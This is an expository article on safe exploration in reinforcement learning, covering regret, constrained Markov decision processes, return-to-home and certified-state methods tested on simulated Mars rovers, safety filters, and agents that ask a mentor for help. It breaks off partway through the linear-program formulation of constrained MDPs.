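# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: constrained Markov decision processes, average value at risk, and what the algorithms guarantee

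## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results, but some of those actions do damage. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, with the example of a robot arm learning to assemble parts in a factory. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random because it hasn't yet learned which movements are better, and it could hit people working nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to let agents that can't be fenced off learn while keeping harm within a stated limit.

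### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the environment's current state s. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), called the transition function, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the obstacles around it, an action might be a motor command, and the reward might be one point per parcel.

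A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability π(a | s) of each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. H stands for the number of steps in an episode and K for the number of episodes of learning. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects in expectation:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. In tasks of fixed length, γ is often simply 1. The E stands for an average over all possible runs, so two policies with the same J may behave very differently in their worst runs.

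An agent that knows P and r can compute the best policy without moving a robot. Reinforcement learning deals with the case where the agent does not know P and has to learn it by acting.

### Exploration, and what regret leaves out

An agent gets data only about the actions it takes. If it always repeats what has worked best so far, it may never discover something better, so it must sometimes take actions that look worse. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the apparent best one otherwise. Another, R-max, assigns the highest possible value to states the agent hardly knows, which leads the agent towards them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that neither method has a mechanism for avoiding danger, and that more sophisticated methods, which follow one coherent exploratory plan over many steps, could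 do more harm than random actions.

A helicopter learning to hover with ε-greedy exploration can crash repeatedly. García and Fernández (2015) used this example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* to show that random exploration is unworkable in dangerous tasks, because the agent has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

The mathematical theory of exploration measures what an agent loses while learning, but only in reward. The measure is regret, which *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy πₖ that the agent played, summed over all K episodes. In an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, or T = KH steps in all, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H√(SAT), and according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement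 learning* (2026) several recent algorithms match that bound. For those algorithms, the average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it.

Regret measures the total reward lost, regardless of how the loss is spread across episodes. Suppose one agent is slow and loses a unit of reward in each of a hundred episodes, while another acts optimally in ninety-nine episodes and once follows a policy that is a hundred units worse because it crashes. Both have the same regret. Regret also leaves out harm that the reward function does not record, such as an injury to a bystander. Seeking low regret can also conflict with caution, because many of the best algorithms rely on optimism. They act on the best reward that the data so far still allow, which favours whatever the agent has not tried. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres,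 Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that standard algorithms do not guarantee that a policy meets safety constraints either during training or after deployment.

### Cost kept apart from reward

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy.

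*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes two problems with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. First, nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that makes the best policy safe doesn't limit what the agent does while it is still looking for that policy.

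One proposal is to record harm as a separate number, the cost c(s, a), and to set a budget d, the most cost the designer will accept. A Markov decision process with such costs and budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, would choose a tolerable collision rate, and the algorithm would raise or lower the penalty for collisions until the car met it. Separating cost from reward also makes the cost function easier to reuse. A cost function for striking a human stays relevant whatever a robot is building, while a reward function for assembling one product may be useless for the next. Critics object that the method only moves the difficulty to the cost function, which someone must still write correctly.

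### The survey of 2015 and the problem statement of 2016

García and Fernández introduced the first widely used classification of safe reinforcement learning methods. They divided the methods into those that change the objective and those that change how the agent explores.

Methods that change the objective replace expected return with the worst-case return, a mixture of return and risk, or return subject to a constraint. An example the survey takes from the researcher Matthias Heger shows why expected return alone can be a poor objective. Of two policies in a three-state MDP, one has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the other always returns 310 + 2γ. Maximising expected return selects the riskier policy, even though its expected return is only one unit higher.

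The other family of methods keeps the objective unchanged and changes how the agent explores. The agent may start from prior knowledge, learn from demonstrations, take advice from a teacher, or consider a risk measure when it picks an action. The winners of the helicopter task at a 2009 competition started an evolutionary search from neural networks that imitated error-free teachers, and allowed only slight changes to those networks. Such prior knowledge helps at the beginning, but it does not cover the new states that the agent reaches once it starts to improve on its teachers.

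The families overlap, because changing the objective also changes which actions an agent tries. According to the survey, most methods that change the objective aim for a safe final policy, and with many of them the agent visits dangerous situations repeatedly until it has estimated the new objective well enough to avoid them. The survey's definition of the field covers both safe learning and a safe final policy, since it includes safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Eleven years later, Kushwaha and colleagues call for safety "during training and deployment" and report that constrained objectives have become the prevalent approach.

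*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience as one of five research problems about accidents. Amodei and colleagues sorted the five by where the design goes wrong, and they placed safe exploration among the cases in which the designer chose the right objective but the agent has too little data to act well on it. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can often hard-code such prohibitions. For example, a helicopter can have a routine that overrides the policy and makes it climb whenever it is too close to the ground. This works when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list them for an agent that runs a power grid.

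"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that exploratory actions should not have consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". By this standard, a harmful trial is acceptable if the agent learns enough from it. A budget, by contrast, rules out any trial that exceeds it, however much the agent would have learned.

### Four demands that go by the same name

"Safe" can describe each step of learning, each episode of learning, the policy that training produces, or that policy once it is deployed. Each of these requirements still allows some kinds of harm.

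Safety at every step requires c(s, a) ≤ d at each step of each episode, including the first. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, call this a hard constraint and rank it as their strongest level of safety. It suits limits such as the torque on a robot's joint, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Harm can still build up over steps that each meet the limit, as when a patient receives many drug doses that are each below the cap but toxic in total. Ensuring safety at every step also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, argue that it is almost impossible without a model of the environment, because the agent could learn that a move is unsafe only by making it.

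Safety in every episode limits the total cost of an episode, so a bad step is acceptable if the rest of the episode keeps the total within the limit. The limit usually applies to the current policy's expected total cost, which lets an individual episode go far over budget if such episodes are rare enough. Mestres and colleagues stress that limiting expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision during an episode.

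Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of collision. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle. A policy that gets stuck against a wall for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.5 per episode and a collision probability of 1 per cent. A policy that touches an obstacle for one step in half of its episodes has the same expected cost, but its collision probability is 50 per cent.

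Requiring only that the final policy be safe allows any amount of harm during training. In one task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, and entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. Two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The environment supplied the distance to the water at every step, but neither algorithm could use it as a constraint.

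In a simulator those hundred breakages do no real damage. Yang and colleagues accordingly hold that an agent needs safe exploration if it learns or continues to learn in the real world, but not if it learns in a good enough simulator. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's compliance separately from the average cost over all of training. Lagrangian methods, which are common, adjust the penalty on cost as learning proceeds. *ProSh* (2025), which presents a method for blocking unsafe actions during training, argues that they tend towards a safe policy but offer no formal guarantee that the final policy is safe.

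Safety in use concerns the environment where the policy is deployed, whose transition probabilities may differ from those of training. Requiring safety only in use, or only of the final policy, permits any harm during learning. A guarantee about the final policy also no longer rules out harm in use once the environment changes. In another environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent learned to cross a bridge over lava, and the test version moved the bridge by one cell. After a million steps of training, Rainbow and A2C averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, and in some runs the agent went straight into the lava. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hard, probabilistic and expected-cost constraints all rely on the assumption that a constraint valid in training remains valid after deployment.

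Some of these demands imply others. If no step ever costs more than d/H, no episode of H steps costs more than d. Requiring every episode to be safe also covers the policy played in the last one, but the algorithm may return a different policy, such as a mixture of all those it has played. Safety in training implies nothing about safety in use unless we also assume that the two environments are alike.

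### A delivery robot

Notions of safety differ even in a task with a single decision. A delivery robot chooses one of three options in each episode, which then ends.

| Option | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 10 | 0 with probability 0.95, 20 with probability 0.05 |
| Long route | 6 | 1 for certain |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The cost of 20 might stand for a collision on a crowded pavement and the cost of 1 for ordinary wear. A policy assigns a probability to each of the three options, so the robot may randomise between them. When the robot has to learn, it starts without the figures for the two routes. After each episode, it observes only the reward and the cost of the option it took.

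## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The delivery robot in the last example starts each episode afresh, even after a collision that might destroy a real robot. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar robot whose losses are permanent. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages more per trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips. Its expected lifetime earnings are 8,910 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

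### Ergodicity and traps

Researchers on safe exploration call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment the agent can recover from every mistake, given enough time. Baumann and colleagues quote a different textbook definition, under which an MDP is ergodic only if every deterministic policy ends up circulating through a single group of states. A stream of rewards is called ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. The rewards on the direct route are not ergodic in this sense, because many robots on their first trip average 89 points while the long-run average of any single robot is zero. From here on, "ergodic" means that the agent can get from any state to any other.

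A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it loses reward forever, such as a crashed helicopter. R-max steers the agent towards states it has rarely visited. This works well in an ergodic MDP because the agent loses only a limited amount of reward before it gets back from a bad state. If the unfamiliar state is a trap, the agent loses reward at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

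Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b permanently moves the agent to a state where it earns nothing. In another environment, the two actions swap roles. The agent cannot tell the environments apart before it acts, so every algorithm's regret grows linearly with time in at least one of them.

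Most theory avoids the problem by assuming either that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. Neither assumption suits a spaceship or a surgical patient, unless the agent can learn in a simulator that captures everything that matters. Without such a simulator, the agent needs some knowledge that it did not gain by trial and error. It can be given probabilities for the possible environments, a limit on how abruptly danger can change from place to place, an engineer's model of the machine, or a person to ask.

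### Policies that can return home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) constrains the agent's actions so that it can return to states it has left, rather than assuming it always can. The paper compares this to a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who at first stays low enough that it will land safely if the power is cut.

Their agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions P, and it updates the belief with each observation. It sets out from a home state s₀ under an exploration policy πₒ. At a random time T, the recall time, the operator calls it back, and it switches to a return policy πᵣ. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

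E[ Pr( the agent reaches s₀ from S_T under πᵣ ) ] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and the expectation E averages over both the possible transition functions and the possible runs up to T. The agent is recalled at each step with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.999 it has 1,000 steps on average. In an ergodic MDP every policy is δ-safe for every δ. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose δ because most real machines have some small chance of breaking whatever they do, so requiring the agent to be certain of returning would rule out almost every policy.

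Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. One of these definitions lists the safe states and actions and forbids the rest. In their counterexample, two policies take the same action in the start state and pass through the same next state. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a third action and is certain to end in a trap. The safety of the shared state depends on what the agent does next and how often, so the state cannot be classified as safe or unsafe by itself.

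The definition requires a single return policy that works across the whole belief. Requiring only that each possible world contain some way home would be too weak. Suppose the way back runs through one state in half of the possible worlds and through another state in the other half. A return policy exists in every world, but the agent doesn't know which one to follow.

Checking safety in a single model that averages the possible worlds can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an action always leads home in one world and never does in the other, and the two worlds are equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never getting home, however often it tries.

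Moldovan and Abbeel proved that, under the correct definition, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about whether an agent can return home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables (possibly negated), and the task is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. In the translation, each entry becomes a state, and the agent can move on from a state only if its entry is true. The belief gives equal probability to every assignment of values, so an agent that leaves home and waits at the far end of the chain of states has some chance of returning exactly when some assignment gives it a path through one true entry per clause, which is also when the formula has a solution.

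Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the averaged model after all, but subtracts a correction for uncertainty at every step:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) ]

where p is the average of P under the belief. The averaged model ignores the link between where an action leads and how easy it is to get home in the worlds where it leads there. Since the probability of getting home lies between 0 and 1, σ is large enough to cover the resulting error. For a move that either always works or never works, and that works with probability q according to the belief, σ equals −2q(1 − q). It is zero when the agent is certain and −0.5 at even odds.

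The algorithm first finds the best return policy in the corrected model, which gives a lower bound v(s) on the probability of getting home from each state s. It then uses these bounds to find the policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus while keeping the corrected probability of return at or above δ. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which a linear program can solve. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again. Because the condition on the corrected probability is stricter than δ-safety, the agent sometimes rules out moves that are safe enough. In one small grid world, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

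### The simulated Mars test

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a satellite height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, which meant it could enter many hollows but not climb out. It measured the heights around it as it drove, with more noise at greater distances. They ran the simulation for 15,000 steps at each safety level and recorded the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the rover's map still was.

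| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious setting more than doubled what it learned, so the safety constraint helped exploration in this terrain. Accepting more risk helped too, and the rover learned almost five times as much at a safety level of 0.70 as at 0.98. At 1.0 it could not explore at all. A rover that checked safety in the averaged model without σ did as badly at 0.98 as the unconstrained one, so the failure in the averaging counterexample also occurs in practice.

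The safety levels are less strict than they look because the rover replans after every step and δ applies to each plan separately. A 98 per cent chance of return under each of thousands of plans does not mean a 98 per cent chance of surviving the whole expedition.

### Certifying states one at a time

Another approach assumes that the agent's movements are predictable but the dangers are unknown. For example, driving north may reliably move a rover one square north, but that square may turn out to be too steep. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm that takes this approach. It extends SafeOpt, an earlier method for tasks such as tuning a drone's controller, where each trial is separate and the agent can test any setting it has certified as safe. A rover, however, has to drive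 to each place it tests and must be able to drive away again.

Each state s has a safety value r(s), which the agent can measure only with noise and which must never fall below a threshold h. The agent starts in a safe seed, a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It also relies on smoothness: between two states at distance d, the safety value changes by at most L·d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered measurements, supplies a confidence interval for r at every state. If l(s′) is the lower end of that interval at a certified state s′, a new state s passes the safety test when

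l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, the safety value changes by at most 0.5 per metre, and measurements show that it is at least 1.2 where the rover stands. Then every place within 2.4 metres of the rover meets the threshold.

Before the rover can go to a state that passes this safety test, the algorithm also checks that the rover can reach it in one step from the certified set and get back to the set through states that have passed the test. Among the certified states, the algorithm looks for those where a favourable measurement would let it certify new ones, picks the most uncertain, and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path.

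Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, every state along the entire run is safe. Unlike δ-safety, this guarantee covers all steps of learning jointly. They also proved that after a finite number of measurements the agent has found, up to a chosen accuracy, every state it could safely reach from the seed. The proofs assume that movements have no randomness, that the seed is safe and that the limit on how fast the safety value can change is correct.

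"Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes" tested SafeMDP on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check whether it could return safely soon reached a state from which it had no safe move. Another version checked only whether it could return, using a map of possible moves that treated the terrain as flat, so it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The agent therefore needs to check both that a state is safe and that it can return safely from there. The test used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, because the theorem's intervals make the agent very cautious. The result is therefore evidence about the narrower intervals,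 which are meant to limit the risk at each iteration and not over the whole run.

### Cheaper certificates

SafeMDP maps the safe area but does not look for reward. A successor, SNO-MDP, explores in the same way and then searches the certified area for a near-optimal policy. Both methods use Gaussian processes. The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much.

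Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, ignores measurements beyond a fixed distance λ, called the bandwidth. It keeps three running sums for each square of the map, and a new measurement changes only the sums for squares within λ. Each update therefore takes the same amount of computation however many measurements the agent has made.

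The assumptions resemble those of SafeMDP: a finite map, known, deterministic movements, a safe seed, well-behaved noise, and a known Lipschitz constant for both reward and safety. Murali and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and its final policy comes within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best policy in the safe area. β, the accuracy at which exploration stops, must exceed L·λ because averaging over neighbours causes an error that more data cannot remove. With their settings of L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap is therefore more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee is fairly loose.

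Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a Martian map of 40 by 40 squares, a sixth of it unsafe. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, and made no unsafe moves, while SNO-MDP made one. Its learned policy earned an average reward of 0.98 per step, against 0.57 for SNO-MDP. They also report that their method found nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different squares. The version of SNO-MDP they used also stops expanding its safe area early, once it judges that the best policy lies inside. The gain in speed is the firmer result, but CoLSafe-MDP expands its safe area more cautiously and needs more iterations to do so.

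### How far certification can expand

All of these methods certify new states using data from states that are already safe. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent cannot expand its safe area indefinitely this way unless the environment has some kind of continuity. The agent takes all its measurements inside the safe area, and without continuity it could not use them to infer anything about states outside it.

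Unlike Turchetta and colleagues, they allow uncertainty about which state an action leads to. For each state and action, their model gives a set of possible next states. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that meet the constraint and whose possible next states all have an action in the zone. An agent inside the zone can therefore stay safe forever, whichever possible next states occur. The algorithm finds the largest such zone and collects data there. It then uses the data and the Lipschitz constant to rule out some of the possible next states, and looks for a larger zone under the improved model. It stops at an equilibrium, when the zone can no longer grow and the model can no longer improve.

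The equilibrium can be much smaller than the zone an agent with a perfect model could use. On three simulated control tasks, the algorithm never violated a constraint. It recovered 100 per cent of the true zone for a mass moving along a line, 96 per cent for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52 per cent for a pendulum. The pendulum's shortfall may be partly due to the algorithm's approximation, which it uses because ruling out every impossible next state exactly is NP-hard.

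The results also depended heavily on what the designer supplied at the start. For the moving mass, the correct Lipschitz constant was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90 the agent still recovered the whole zone, but with an estimate of 2.00 it recovered only about 1 per cent. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the agent may then rule out next states that can occur. Initial knowledge of the dynamics mattered as much. When the agent knew the exact dynamics only within one grid unit of the resting point, it recovered less than half a per cent of the zone. When it knew them within two grid units in position and speed, it recovered the whole zone.

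### Correcting each action

Where engineers already have a good model of the machine, they can skip certification and correct each action before it takes effect. Yang and colleagues describe the usual method, a safety filter, which some researchers call a shield. When the policy proposes an action that would take the agent out of a feasible zone, the filter substitutes one that keeps it inside. Engineers usually design the zone by hand and tend to make it too small, which keeps the agent safe but restricts it more than necessary.

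ATACOM, a method for robots, builds the constraint into the space of possible actions. It represents a limit on the state s as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, so that k(s) + μ = 0. For an arm 30 centimetres from a wall, μ would be 30 centimetres. The pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the controller allows only movements along it. As the arm nears the wall, μ shrinks and the controller scales down any movement towards the wall, reaching zero at the wall. The learning algorithm can propose any action, and the robot carries out a corrected version.

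This correction slowed learning because it also damped movements away from the wall, so a robot that got close had trouble leaving. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, switch a constraint on only when the proposed action would bring the robot closer to the limit. This keeps the original method's safety guarantee, which requires a perfect model of the robot and perfect constraints. With such a model, a robot can stay safe from its first step, but the guarantee doesn't cover a hazard the engineers left out.

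### Why an agent that must learn everything destroys itself

Every method described so far rules out some environments in advance. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make a three-premise argument about an agent that rules out almost none.

At the start, the agent cannot rule out any computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The environment may have traps, may change over time, and never resets.

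The agent is also asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any of these environments the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. This is a weaker requirement than low regret. An agent in a trap satisfies it, because no policy does better from inside the trap.

The last premise, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, so the agent never settles permanently into near-maximal reward.

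From these premises Cohen and colleagues derive that the agent tries everything, in the sense that it carries out every computable plan infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying a plan after the tenth attempt, it could not distinguish the true environment from a computable one that is identical until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward for ever. In that second environment the agent would remain far from optimal for ever, which contradicts the premise that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

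If there is always some plan with at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the probability that the agent survives n attempts at such plans is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. At ε = 0.01, fewer than 1 per cent of agents survive 500 attempts. So, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually runs out of such plans to try. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such plans left "incapacitated", arguing that in the real world any agent that can do much at all can also harm itself. They grant that the term would not suit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself. The term is also open to dispute because an agent might run out of dangerous plans by making its surroundings safe.

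The theorem gives no time by which destruction occurs, and it does not apply to an agent that fails to meet one of its premises. SafeMDP, for example, is not designed to learn every environment. Its smoothness assumption excludes environments where safety changes abruptly, and it never explores states it cannot certify as safe.

An agent can also give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible environment by its probability, explores only while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and the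 agent is better off not trying again. Such an agent may miss a large reward forever. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour, given the consequences of asymptotic optimality.

### Asking for help

Someone who already knows the dangers can do the risky part of exploring. Kosoy analyzed an agent that can delegate any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, and otherwise it delegates.

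With a discount factor γ, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proved an upper bound on the average loss per step that shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼, and an upper bound on the number of delegations that grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^−¼. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on average loss falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations grows about tenfold. Both bounds also grow roughly in proportion to the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so a long list makes them useless unless the agent plans very far ahead. A small risk of a trap remains, because the agent discards hypotheses that have become improbable, and one of those might be true.

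Cohen and colleagues removed the restriction to a finite list. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments. Instead of exploring by itself, it hands control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. The mentor does not need to be good at the task, but the designer must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. Mentee is idealised, because nobody can compute exact probabilities over all computable environments.

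Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, did without Bayesian beliefs. At each step their agent receives an input, such as a description of a patient, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs, so they define regret over T steps as

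R = μ₁μ₂…μ_T for the mentor − μ₁μ₂…μ_T for the agent

They require this total to approach zero as T grows. The usual requirement, that the average loss per step approach zero, would be far too weak. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of an irreversible mistake at each step has a tiny average loss, but only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a mistake for 1,000 steps.

The agent decides when to ask by assuming local generalization, which means that an action the mentor recommended in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the present one. As in SafeMDP, the difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations, but here the agent doesn't need to know L. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless proved that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor never fails.

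The result improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. Both the regret and the rate of asking then approach zero. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on someone learning a rule from it. Some very simple classes fail this condition, such as rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than x metres" with x unknown. For these, a weaker condition, a finite VC dimension, is enough, provided that nobody can choose the exact inputs to mislead the agent.

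The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a mentor with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may have about the same chance. It also doesn't cover how well the agent does its job apart from avoiding catastrophe. But the agent needs no resets and never has to observe a cost. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with two algorithms that satisfy initially unknown constraints in constrained MDPs without outside help, but require periodic resets, observed costs and a policy that the designer already knows to be safe by some margin.

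## Safety as a limit on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

Methods such as SafeMDP keep an agent out of states that it cannot certify as safe. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) allows some harm in any state, as long as the expected total stays within a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others below fixed limits. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent usually maximises reward while keeping expected harm within limits.

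Let J_c(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π, computed like J(π) but with the cost c(s, a), here never negative, in place of the reward r(s, a). For a budget d, the problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A task with several kinds of harm has a cost function and a budget for each kind. The expectation averages over the starting state, the environment's random transitions and the policy's random choices. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the constraint limits this average, not the cost of every run.

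### Why working backwards fails

An agent that knows the transition function of an ordinary MDP can find the best policy by backward induction. It finds the best action and its value in each state at the last step, then uses those values to choose actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this method can fail under a budget, because the best action in one state may depend on the costs the agent incurs in others.

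A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives an example with two starting points. In an equivalent version with non-negative costs, an agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 at no cost. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, for no reward and a cost of 1, or cross over, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. The expected cost per episode must not exceed 1. If half of all episodes start on the left, the agent can cross in all of those. If three quarters start on the left, it can cross in only a third of those, and if all of them do, it can never cross. So an agent on the left cannot choose correctly without knowing how often episodes start on the right.

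Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the designer therefore has to solve the problem again whenever the distribution of starting states changes. They derive upper bounds on the best reward under the new distribution, which show whether solving it again could be worthwhile. The old policy may also exceed the budget. In the example, a policy that always crosses has an expected cost of exactly 1 when half the episodes start on the left, and 2 when they all do.

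### A linear program over visits

Planning in a CMDP becomes simpler if the unknown is how often the agent visits each state, rather than what it does there. The occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. With γ = 1, expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities:

J(π) = Σ over h, s, a of q_h(s, a) r(s, a)

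J_c(π) = Σ over h, s, a of q_h(s, a) c(s, a)

Altman characterised the occupancy measures that policies can achieve, which reduces the control problem to a linear program, meaning one with a linear objective and linear constraints. Efroni and colleagues write out the version for episodes of H steps, which maximises the first sum under four constraints.

The budget requires the second sum to be at most d.

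For every state s, the sum of q₁(s, a) over all actions must equal μ(s), the probability that an episode starts in s, because the agent has no influence over where it begins.

The flow condition links each step to the next:

Σ over a of q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) q_h(s, a)

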